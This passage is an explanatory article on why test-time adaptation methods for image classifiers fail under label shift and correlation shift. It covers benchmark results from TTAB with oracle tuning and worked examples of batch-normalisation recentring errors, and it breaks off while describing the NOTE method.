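# Why test-time adaptation fails on correlation shift and label shift, even with favourable tuning

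## What is test-time adaptation, and what are correlation shift and label shift?

Test-time adaptation is a family of techniques that change a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, guided only by unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Engineers normally freeze a model after training and then deploy it, which works well while the data in use (the target) resemble the training data (the source). When the two differ, accuracy often falls. Adaptation methods try to correct this without labels or training data, because usually nobody is available to label the new inputs, and the training data may be unavailable because of privacy or size.

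*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) traces test-time adaptation to speech recognition in 1998, when researchers adjusted a recogniser to a new speaker using unlabelled speech. Work on deep networks grew rapidly from around 2020, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 recent papers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats adaptation as a special case of test-time learning, the broader practice of updating deployed models, including language models, from feedback they get in use.

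Test-time adaptation methods have generally worked well on blurred and noisy images. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that this success mostly does not extend to correlation shift and label shift, even when the experimenters tuned the methods with the true test labels. Papers use both terms loosely, so they need exact definitions.

### One classifier, three changes

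Suppose a classifier sorts pictures from a nature reserve's cameras into waterbirds and landbirds. In its training pictures, most waterbirds were in front of water and most landbirds were in front of trees. First, rain smears the lenses and blurs every picture. Later, when the lenses are clean again, the autumn migration raises the share of pictures showing waterbirds from a third to nine tenths. Finally, the wardens move the cameras inland, where the ducks sit on grass.

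Write $x$ for the picture and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution of the two splits up in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The smeared lens causes *covariate shift*. The distribution of pictures, $p(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label given a picture, $p(y\mid x)$, stays fixed, so a smeared picture of a duck is still labelled "duck". Xiao and Snoek note that the large majority of adaptation methods address covariate shift.

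Migration causes *label shift*, where the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, does not. This changes the best answer for an unclear picture. If a silhouette fits both classes equally well, the probability that it is a waterbird is the share of waterbirds in the stream, so it rises from a third to nine tenths.

Moving the cameras causes *correlation shift*, and describing it takes a third variable, the background $a$. The look of a class is a mixture over backgrounds:

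$$p(x\mid y)=\sum_a p(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid y,a)$$

Under correlation shift, $p(a\mid y)$ changes, which is how often each kind of bird appears on each background. A duck on grass looks the way the few ducks on grass looked in training, so $p(x\mid y,a)$ stays the same. The background is a spurious feature because it predicted the label in training but does not reliably do so elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues call this an attribute-relationship shift. Xiao and Snoek would probably classify it as conditional shift, where $p(y)$ stays the same and $p(x\mid y)$ changes.

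The boundaries between these types of shift are not always sharp. When the bird is clearly visible, it determines the label, so the true $p(y\mid x)$ barely changes with the background. The inland cameras could then be called a case of covariate shift, where the errors arise because the model learned to rely on the background. In other datasets, such as ColoredMNIST (described below), the reliable feature is itself noisy, so $p(y\mid x)$ does change.

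Papers also use "label shift" for a stream in which images of the same class arrive together. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, a thousand per class. If a model receives them in class order, 64 at a time, it gets about fifteen batches of only aeroplanes, then about fifteen of only cars, and so on. Each class still makes up 10% of the stream, so there is no label shift by the definition above, but almost every batch looks like an extreme case of it. A better name is a class-ordered stream. The distinction matters because the reserve in migration season needs one lasting correction for the new mix, whereas a class-ordered stream needs either a correction that changes as quickly as the classes do or a method whose output does not depend on the rest of the batch. Zhao and colleagues test the two separately, but they also describe their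 label-shift data as "non-i.i.d. test streams", which could mean either. Readers therefore have to check how each paper drew its data.

### What each method changes

The simplest method touches only batch normalisation. A layer of this kind centres each feature on its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. A deployed network normally keeps using the means and variances of its training data. BN_Adapt, which Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tried on damaged photographs, recomputes them from the test inputs. For a batch of $n$ images the new mean is a weighted average of the source mean $\mu_s$ and the test mean $\mu_t$:

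$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The variance follows the same rule. $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep, measured in images, and $N=0$ discards them. The method relies on blur or noise mostly shifting and stretching the features inside the network, so that centring and scaling them afresh undoes much of the harm. It raised a standard 50-layer network's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 50.7%.

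Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, kept this step and added some learning. Tent re-estimates the means and variances on each batch, and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. It does so by gradient descent on the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c)$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high for hedged predictions and low for confident ones. With natural logarithms, a 60/40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67 and a 95/5 split has 0.20. The argument for pushing it down is that confident predictions are more often right, and Wang and colleagues showed this on corrupted images. Nothing in the formula refers to the right answer, though. They also reported a failure: on a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house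 numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced SHOT, which uses pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions treated as true. SHOT freezes the final classification layer and updates the feature extractor beneath it. It averages the target features into a centre for each class, gives every image the label of the nearest centre, and trains the extractor on those labels. Its loss also lowers the entropy of each prediction and pushes the average prediction towards an equal share for every class. The equal-share term stops the model from putting everything into one class, but it makes the substantial assumption that the classes are about equally common in the target data.

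*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduced T3A, which replaces the weights of the last layer and leaves the features unchanged. T3A stores the features of each test image under the class the model predicts and drops those whose predictions have the highest entropy. It then uses the average of each class, called its prototype, as the new weights, without any gradient steps. *BP-TTA* (2026) also uses prototypes, but it keeps them as running averages of the features of high-confidence images and trains the features towards them.

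These methods leave the original training largely unchanged, but test-time training (TTT) modifies it. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network with two branches on top of shared layers, one for the main task and one for predicting whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. At test time, the software rotates each new image itself, so it knows the correct angle and can keep training the shared layers to predict rotation, in the hope that this also helps the network recognise birds.

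*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) makes a few dozen altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions over them, and takes one gradient step on all the parameters to lower the entropy of that average. The average has low entropy only if the model confidently gives the same answer for all the copies. If the model were sure of "duck" on half the copies and "crow" on the rest, the average would have high entropy even though each single prediction had low entropy.

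Methods also differ in whether they keep their updates. *Episodic* adaptation restores the original model after every batch or image, so a bad update affects only that batch or image. *Online* adaptation carries the updated model forward to the next batch, so information about the target builds up, but mistakes can too. The online version of Sun and colleagues' method was still gaining accuracy on damaged images towards the end of a stream of 50,000. MEMO is episodic by design, while T3A accumulates its stored features. SHOT originally used a third arrangement, making several passes over the whole target set before any final prediction. Tent predicts before it updates by default, so an episodic version has to run each batch through the network again for the update to affect any predictions. Zhao and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on whether to reset the model, and they ran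 most of the methods both ways.

### The test sets and the failing group

ImageNet-C is the usual test of covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It consists of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, altered by 15 kinds of synthetic corruption spanning noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each kind is applied at five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The labels and class frequencies are unchanged. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from smaller images.

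For label shift, Zhao and colleagues drew class proportions for clean CIFAR-10 images from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the proportions tend to be. With ten classes, the chance that two images sampled with the same proportions belong to the same class averages $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha)$. An even mix would give 10%, compared with 18% at $\alpha=1$, 55% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 92% at $\alpha=0.01$, where a typical stream is nearly all one class.

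These streams appear to change the overall mix of images, not just their order. The unadapted model's error varies between trials (7.8% ± 2.3 points for $\alpha=0.01$), and reordering a fixed set of images cannot change a frozen model's total error. The starting error is also low because the images are uncorrupted, so adaptation can reduce it only slightly but could increase it a lot.

ColoredMNIST isolates correlation shift in handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every set. Each image is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label (red for 1, green for 0) 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

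The shape of a red 3 points to label 0 and its colour to label 1. By Bayes' rule, label 1 has a probability of 75% in the second training set, so trusting the colour is the right policy there. In the test set, the probability for the same image is under 4%. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where a model that ignored colour could have reached 75%. Random guessing scores 50%, so an adapted model can gain many points on this dataset and still do worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues describe a red and blue variant in their benchmark, with slightly different correlations.

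In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The second figure is its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature (here, the background) that it handles worst.

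Average accuracy can stay high despite this failure because it weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, and at that share a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy a frozen model can have on a target that contains the same four groups in other proportions, because accuracy there is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. Label shift changes the weights by class, and correlation shift changes how classes pair with backgrounds. On a reserve with only ducks on grass, the accuracy of the network that averaged 97.3% could drop to 60%, but no lower. Zhao and colleagues therefore score Waterbirds by worst-group error. An adapted model has no such lower bound,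 because its accuracy on each group depends on the stream it has adapted to.

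## How do the methods perform when tuning is made favourable?

When an adaptation method fails a test, poor settings may be to blame. Engineers who deploy a model can do little about this, because tuning normally requires labels they don't have. Researchers who build a benchmark can use its labels to give every method something close to its best chance, as Zhao and colleagues did in TTAB, a benchmark for test-time adaptation (ICML 2023). Such tuning overstates how well a method would perform in use, but it also makes poor settings a much weaker explanation for any failure that remains.

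TTAB runs all the methods with the same code on ten datasets, which Zhao and colleagues sort into five types of shift. Three types change how the images look: covariate shift (corrupted photographs), "natural shift" (newly collected photographs of the original categories) and "domain generalisation" (changes of style, such as from paintings in training to sketches in testing). The other two are label shift and correlation shift, which Zhao and colleagues call spurious correlation shift.

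The number of methods is nine in the published abstract, ten in the preprint's abstract and eleven in the current code. They include BN_Adapt, Tent, SHOT, T3A, TTT and MEMO. EATA and SAR refine Tent by skipping images whose predictions look unreliable. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAR, which also resets the model when its entropy falls too low. CoTTA trains the model to agree with a second, "teacher" copy of itself and restores some of the original weights at random. NOTE is meant for streams in which consecutive images tend to share a class.

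### How much depends on the settings

Zhao and colleagues tested Tent on noisy CIFAR-10 images, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates per batch. The best combination gave 73.7% accuracy and the worst gave 14.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Whether Tent appears to work can therefore depend on which settings a researcher tries.

Tent's objective, low entropy, is a poor guide to which settings will fail. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that puts every image in the same class with full confidence has very low entropy and very low accuracy. The paper also measured how much accuracy varied across settings for several methods, using corrupted ImageNet images in batches of ten. The unadapted model was right 18.0% of the time. EATA reached 36.0% with its best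 settings but only 18.7% at the median, so about half of the settings tried gained less than a point or did harm. Tent varied less, with 31.4% at best and 28.8% at the median.

Settings that suit one network also transfer poorly to others. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) applied settings that suited one 50-layer network to another of the same design, whose training had differed only in minor details. It found that methods which update the network did not keep their gains across such changes. Published comparisons therefore reflect both the quality of a method and how carefully it was tuned. Zhao and colleagues wanted to separate the two.

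### Choosing with the true labels

Most of the methods produce a series of models on each batch, one after every update. Oracle model selection uses the true labels to choose from this series. Write $x_t$ for the images in batch $t$, $y_t$ for their true labels, and $U$ for the method's ordinary update, which sees only the images. Starting from parameters $\theta_t^{(0)}$, the method takes up to $M$ steps:

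$$\theta_t^{(m)}=U\big(\theta_t^{(m-1)},x_t\big),\qquad m=1,\dots,M$$

The oracle then picks the step after which the model classified the batch best:

$$m_t^*=\arg\max_m\ \mathrm{accuracy}\big(\theta_t^{(m)};x_t,y_t\big)$$

Suppose a batch holds 64 pictures from the nature reserve's cameras. The model gets 45 right after one step, 51 after two and 47 after three. The oracle keeps the version after two steps, and the benchmark records 51 out of 64. The oracle uses the labels only to choose when to stop. They never enter $U$, so the method still learns from unlabelled pictures alone.

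Nobody could deploy an oracle like this, since anyone who had the labels wouldn't need the model, but it is useful for measurement. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), an audit of adaptation in models that match images with text, explains that an oracle puts a number on how much better selection could do. A small gain can then be reported as a share of the available improvement. In the audit, for example, one selection score captured 4.5% of it.

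Zhao and colleagues applied the oracle under two protocols. In the episodic protocol, every batch starts from the source model, so $\theta_t^{(0)}=\theta_0$. In the online protocol, each batch starts from the version of the model that the oracle selected for the previous batch, so $\theta_t^{(0)}=\theta_{t-1}^{(m^*)}$. For the online protocol, they also ran a grid search for the best hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before a run.

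Using only one protocol would have been unfair to some methods. Zhang and colleagues had compared both versions of Tent on corrupted ImageNet images, using a 50-layer network and an error score scaled so that an older reference network gets 100. The score fell from 76.7 to 64.7 with episodic Tent and to 54.4 with online Tent, so much of Tent's benefit came from carrying its adaptation forward. MEMO, by contrast, resets because it overfits to the single image it adapts to, as *RDumb* (2023) notes.

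### Why the best model for one batch can be the wrong one to keep

When the model is reset between batches, the step chosen for one batch does not affect any other batch. Choosing the best step for each batch therefore gives the best total, which is a true upper bound for that learning rate and range of steps.

Without resets, choosing the most accurate version of the model on each batch no longer guarantees the best average accuracy. Suppose the oracle can choose between two versions on the first batch, one with 90% accuracy and one with 88%. It picks the first, but that version has started to overfit and can reach at most 60% on the second batch, where the other would have reached 80%. The oracle therefore averages 75%, when 84% was possible. Zhao and colleagues call this problem *online batch dependency* and consider it the main reason tuning is so hard.

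The oracle's online result is an estimate of a method's potential. A better sequence of choices may exist, since checking every sequence is infeasible. The CIFAR-10 test set makes 157 batches of up to 64 images. With ten possible step counts per batch, there are $10^{157}$ possible sequences, and the oracle evaluates 1,570 models.

Other work suggests that both hyperparameter selection and model updates can overfit to the current part of the stream. Li et al., in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection*, had people label a few images from the stream and used those labels to choose hyperparameters. They needed several forms of regularisation to stop the choice from overfitting to the local stretch of data. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) studied a model on a stream whose class mix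 kept changing. Direct updates biased the model towards whichever classes were currently common, until it predicted a single class for every input.

Choosing one configuration for a whole run avoids this difficulty. Cygert and colleagues did this, also using true labels, so their figure is the best result within the grid they searched, regardless of what happens between batches. They still call the approach overoptimistic, and add that it can favour methods with more hyperparameters, because these offer more chances of finding a good configuration.

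Choosing with labels can also raise the score through luck. If ten people each classified a batch of 64 two-class images by tossing a coin, each would average 50%, but the best of the ten would average about 60%. With one image per batch, at least one of the ten would be right 99.9% of the time. Successive versions of the same model are much more alike than ten coin-tossers, so the actual gain from luck is smaller, but it can only raise the score on the batch used for the choice. The online results therefore contain one bias in the methods' favour and one against them, and it is hard to say which is larger.

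### What the tuning left alone

The searches varied how far and how fast a method changes the model's parameters, but not its loss function or which parameters it updates. Tent therefore still minimised entropy by updating the normalisation layers at every point on the grid. A better step size does not help much if minimising the loss moves the parameters in the wrong direction.

The search also excluded the source model. According to the code page, Zhao and colleagues trained their base models to predict image rotations alongside the main task, as TTT requires, so that all the methods could start from the same models. The released training scripts use networks with 18 layers for ColoredMNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Waterbirds, with batch normalisation by default. The example configuration sets the batch size to 64.

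These choices may matter as much as the learning rate. TTAB's second main finding is that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality and properties of the starting model. In earlier results from Zhang and colleagues, for example, online Tent lowered the corruption score of a 50-layer network by 22.3 points but that of a small vision transformer, a newer kind of network with a better starting score, by only 2.6. When they let Tent update all of the transformer's parameters, its error on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, rose by 21.8 points.

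The oracle apparently also lacked the option of leaving the model unadapted. If the frozen source model had been a candidate for every batch, the oracle would have chosen it whenever adaptation did harm, and no method could have performed worse than the source model. Several methods performed far worse. Tent's candidates, for example, all include the new batch-normalisation statistics, so none of them is the unchanged source model.

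### Corrupted images

The methods perform well on corrupted images, even when tuned without an oracle. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tuned each method on one task, such as Gaussian noise, and used those settings for the other corruptions. At the highest severity, recomputing the normalisation statistics raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.5% to 79.0%, and SAR reached 82.0%. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 18.2% for the unadapted model, 31.7% with recomputed statistics, 43.8% with Tent and 48.3% with EATA. Zhao and colleagues also found clear gains on corrupted images.

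The advantage shrinks when the change is harder to describe as a distortion. Yu and colleagues saw less benefit from new statistics when photographs gave way to clip art or paintings. Cygert and colleagues gave Tent its best settings on DomainNet-126, which has changes of this kind, and it still lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 52.2%. AdaContrast, which trains the model to give consistent features to altered copies of an image, raised accuracy to 56.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers find them difficult, Zhang and colleagues found that online Tent raised the transformer's error from 73.9% to 82.1%.

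Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A batch of equally noisy pictures contains much information about the noise, which a method can use to correct all of them. If 64 pictures are difficult for unrelated reasons, the batch contains no comparable information. Correlation shift and label shift do change which backgrounds or classes are common in the batch, but the methods in TTAB cannot reliably distinguish this from a distortion.

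### Correlation shift

The main results for the two difficult shifts, all as error rates from Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, are these:

| Test set | Unadapted | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 85.6% | 67.1% with the best method |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 29.1% | T3A 22.3%; online Tent 24.2%; BN_Adapt 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, label shift with $\alpha=0.01$ | 7.8% | MEMO 0.1%; NOTE roughly 7.8%; Tent about 76%; BN_Adapt 77.8% |

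On ColoredMNIST the best method reduced error by 18.5 percentage points, but every method still did worse than random guessing. If the benchmark's variant keeps the label noise of the original dataset, a model that ignores colour would have 25% error, and the best method closed about three tenths of the gap to that level.

The frozen model's predictions contain plenty of information, since swapping its two answers, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0, would cut the error from 85.6% to 14.4%. The oracle can only choose among the versions a method produces, and it would have selected a model this accurate if there had been one. On this dataset the updates evidently did not lead anywhere near a good model, which suggests that the problem is the updates themselves more than the difficulty of knowing when to stop.

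Some methods helped on Waterbirds, so adaptation does not always fail on correlation shift. T3A reduced the worst-group error by 6.8 points, almost a quarter, and online Tent reduced it by 4.9 points, but BN_Adapt increased it by 9 points. The error before adaptation was also lower than usual, as the ordinarily trained network that Sagawa and colleagues tested had a worst-group error of 40%.

The gap between Tent and BN_Adapt shows roughly how much Tent's learning steps contribute. Error was 38.1% with new statistics alone, and 24.2% when the steps were added and the oracle chose among them. On this dataset, the steps reduced error by more than the new statistics had increased it. This is not enough to conclude that entropy minimisation suits correlation shift in general, because the oracle used labels to choose the stopping points and the same procedure did worse than random guessing on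 ColoredMNIST.

T3A's success does not make it a safe default either. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, which used different networks and no oracle, T3A lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 53.6% to 37.7%. The most successful method in one setting was therefore among the worst in another, which fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusions. They write on their code page that no existing method could handle all the common classes of shift even with oracle tuning, and in their published abstract that the methods "systematically struggle with certain types" of shift. Both statements are consistent with partial successes like T3A's on Waterbirds. Later methods have also done better on both datasets, and *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is among the more recent papers to report gains.

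### Label shift

The effects are much larger under label shift. BN_Adapt raised the error from 7.8% to 77.8%, not far below the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. Tent's steps recovered less than two points of this, though they had recovered much more on Waterbirds. Both methods therefore made a good classifier nearly useless when the mix of classes changed.

NOTE avoided this and ended up with roughly the same error as the unadapted model. Since NOTE was designed for such streams, this is a success, but only in preventing harm, because NOTE did not benefit from the class imbalance. A method that recognised how heavily one class dominates these streams could have brought the error close to zero by assigning every ambiguous image to that class.

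MEMO's error of 0.1% appears to show that it did benefit from the favourable tuning. The result is strange, though, because nothing about MEMO would lead us to expect near-perfect accuracy on clean photographs. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, Zhang and colleagues had found that MEMO reduced the error only from 9.2% to 7.3%, and that averaging the predictions over altered copies of each image, without adaptation, did equally well.

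The most likely explanation, inferred from the set-up, is that the model collapsed onto one class and the oracle tuning favoured settings that produced this collapse. If the class proportions are fixed throughout a stream, the share of the stream that belongs to a randomly chosen image's class follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+\alpha$ and $9\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.01$, a single class supplies more than 99.9% of the images in about 54% of streams. A model that always predicted that class would have an error below 0.1% on such a stream. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that MEMO tended to predict one label with maximal confidence, whatever the input, when it kept its updates from one input to the next.

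On a balanced stream, collapse ruins accuracy on a batch, so the oracle would choose an earlier step. But if a batch contains only cars and the model has collapsed onto "car", the collapsed model may well score highest of all the candidates, in which case the oracle selects it.

Answering "car" every time is the right policy for a stream in which nearly everything is a car. But we cannot tell from the 0.1% whether MEMO would adopt this policy at the right moment without labels, or whether the adapted model could still recognise a lorry. Running MEMO for a fixed number of steps and then testing the adapted model on a balanced set would answer both questions.

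The seventy-point collapse in TTAB reflects the kind of network tested as much as the label shift. Niu and colleagues found that an imbalanced mix of classes biases the batch statistics on which BN_Adapt and Tent depend. Models that normalise each image separately were more stable in their experiments, although entropy minimisation could still make them collapse under severe corruption. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a vision transformer, which has no batch normalisation, on clean images with a few common classes and many rare ones. SAR and several newer methods changed its accuracy by less than half a point.

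Stable accuracy is a low standard, though. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studied methods for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions, on streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. Accuracy held fairly steady, but the methods did not use the recent images in the stream to judge which classes were likely to come next.

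## Why does a change in class frequencies break adaptation?

In Zhao and colleagues' label-shift test, recomputing the normalisation statistics raised a classifier's error from 7.8% to 77.8%, even though the images were clean. The same failure can occur with only two classes and one feature.

### Subtracting the wrong mean

Suppose the reserve's classifier measures one feature of each picture. The feature averages +2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds, with a variance of 1 around each average, and the classifier labels a picture "waterbird" when the feature is above 0. The two classes were equally common in training, so the overall mean was 0. The classifier mislabels a picture when its feature lies more than two standard deviations from its class average, toward the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time.

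Then the migration arrives, and waterbirds make up 90% of a batch. The batch mean is now

$$0.9\times 2+0.1\times(-2)=1.6$$

BN_Adapt subtracts this mean, which moves the waterbirds to an average of +0.4 and the landbirds to −3.6, while the threshold stays at 0. The classifier now gets almost every landbird right, but 34% of the waterbirds fall below the threshold. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the error is

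$$0.9\,\Phi(-0.4)+0.1\,\Phi(-3.6)\approx 31\%$$

In a batch of waterbirds only, the subtraction centres the whole class on the threshold, and the error is 50%. Milder imbalance causes much less error, such as 3.6% in a 60/40 batch. Batch normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, but this does not change any answers because the threshold is 0.

The same subtraction fully corrects the problem it was designed for. If a smeared lens adds 3 to the feature in every picture and the classes are equally common, the class averages become +5 for waterbirds and +1 for landbirds. The frozen classifier then mistakes 84% of landbirds for waterbirds, and its overall error is 42%. Subtracting the batch mean of 3 restores the averages to +2 and −2 and the error to its original 2.3%.

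A batch mean of 1.6 could therefore come from a lens that adds 1.6 to balanced classes, or from a clean lens and a 90/10 mix. BN_Adapt makes the same correction either way. In the migration, that correction goes in the wrong direction. Subtracting 1.6 from every picture is equivalent to raising the threshold to 1.6, which makes the model less likely to answer "waterbird" when waterbirds have become common. The best threshold for the new mix is about −0.55, which would lower the error to 1.2%.

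The same thing happens with more classes. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) proves this for four classes at the corners of a rectangle. When one class becomes more common, centring causes its images to be misclassified as other classes more often than the reverse, and most often as the nearest class. Jang and Chung also saw this in real networks, using versions of CIFAR-10-C in which the most common class had up to 100 times as many images as the rarest. This is label shift in the strict sense because the overall class frequencies change. At 100 to 1, BN_Adapt did worse than no adaptation, even though the images had the kind of corruption it normally corrects. The common classes were affected most, and the confusions were between similar-looking classes, such as aeroplanes and ships or cats and dogs.

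In a real network with thousands of features, the common class is still harmed most, and *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. In the last layers of a well-trained network, the images of each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions. Subtracting the mean of one cluster moves that class towards its decision boundary and barely moves the others. In early layers the classes overlap, so their means differ less and the subtraction does less harm. When Vianna and colleagues recomputed the statistics only up to a chosen layer of a 26-layer network, accuracy on clean single-class batches fell slowly at first and then faster as they included later layers.

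The damage depends on how much the class mix differs from the training mix, so even a balanced batch can lower accuracy. Vianna and colleagues trained a model to detect fatty livers on ultrasound images, 84% of which showed the disease. Using new statistics changed accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1% on test images from the same source with the same class proportions. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.2% on a balanced set, and from 51.6% to 21.9% on healthy livers alone.

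### Learning from lopsided predictions

Tent's entropy steps can fail in a different way. Entropy is highest for pictures near the threshold, so if Tent could change only the threshold, it would move the threshold towards a region with few pictures.

With class averages of +2 and −2 and no re-centring, that region is the gap between the two classes. When 90% of the pictures are waterbirds, the emptiest part of the gap is slightly closer to the landbirds, so the threshold moves in the right direction and stops at that emptiest part. In this case, entropy minimisation does no harm and can help.

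Now suppose heavy rain blurs the pictures so much that the averages shrink to +1 and −1. With nine waterbirds to every landbird, there is no longer a gap between the classes. Pictures become steadily rarer below the waterbird average, so the threshold keeps falling until it is below all the landbirds and the model always predicts "waterbird". Its error on this stream is 10%, compared with 16% for the frozen model. But when landbirds become common again, the adapted model labels them as waterbirds too.

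Online adaptation makes this more likely. If the model carried over from one batch is already biased towards waterbirds, it labels more of the next batch as waterbirds, and the update strengthens the bias. This is an example of the error accumulation described in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024). At the extreme, the model gives every input the same label. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports this collapse even in networks without batch normalisation, so the entropy steps can cause it on their own.

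Re-centring thus tends to make the model predict a common class too rarely, while entropy minimisation can make it predict that class too often. These effects do not reliably cancel out. In a batch with only one class, for example, re-centring puts the threshold in the middle of the cluster. The pictures on either side then push the threshold equally hard in opposite directions, so the entropy steps have no consistent direction.

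This may explain a result from Vianna and colleagues, who gave a network batches of clean ImageNet images from a single class. The unadapted model was right on 70.8% of these images. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy by 70.0 points, to under 1%. Tent, with ten updates per batch, lowered it by the same amount, so the updates made no visible difference.

### Keeping the training statistics where classes matter

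If the batch mean does the damage, one repair is to stop using it for the features that depend most on class. Vianna and colleagues' method, Hybrid-TTN, does this one channel at a time (a channel is one feature, measured at every position in the image). Before deployment, an engineer runs training images of a single class $c$ through the network and records how far each channel's mean and standard deviation move from their usual values:

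$$d_c=(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2$$

A high score means the channel responds strongly to that class. At test time, Hybrid-TTN keeps the training statistics for the most class-sensitive channels and recomputes the statistics for the rest. The share of channels that keep their training statistics rises from zero in the first normalisation layer to 100% in the last. Hybrid-TTN runs each batch twice. It weights all classes equally when it ranks the channels in the first pass, then weights each class in the second pass by how often the first pass predicted it.

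On the one-class ImageNet batches, Hybrid-TTN lowered accuracy by 22.4 points relative to the frozen model, compared with 70.0 points for Tent. It did better on one-class CIFAR-10 batches, where it lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on clean images but raised it by 3.8 points at the highest corruption severity.

Most of the protection comes from the rule that more channels are protected in later layers. On clean one-class CIFAR-10 batches, using new statistics in every channel caused a loss of 75.1 points. Applying this rule with randomly chosen channels reduced the loss to 21.9 points. Adding the class scores reduced it to 14.1, and adding the second pass reduced it to 8.0. Giving the method the true class mix reduced it only to 7.8, so the rough estimate from the first pass was good enough on clean images.

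In these experiments, updates from one batch do not carry over to the next. The order of the stream does not matter, because the class mix has changed in all the data the method receives. Across the different class mixes and corruptions, only Hybrid-TTN had a better median rank than the unadapted model on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Storing a balanced sample

Larger batches are another possible repair when a stream is ordered by class, because the classes even out over time and a larger batch covers more of them. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) rearranged CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. The unadapted model's error was 42.3% in either order, as it should be if only the order changes. Tent's error was 18.8% on the shuffled stream and 76.4% on the class-ordered one. Larger batches recovered some of the loss for most methods. They would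 not help the reserve during the migration, where they would only estimate the misleading mean of 1.6 more precisely.

NOTE has two parts. The first corrects the normalisation for each image without using the rest of the batch, and only when the image looks unusual. Suppose a channel with a training mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has values at 64 positions in the image. By chance alone, the average over those positions would vary with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$. NOTE ignores deviations of up to four times this amount, or 0.5, and corrects only for the excess. An image that averages 0.3 keeps the training mean of 0, while one that averages 1.1 gets a mean of 0.6.

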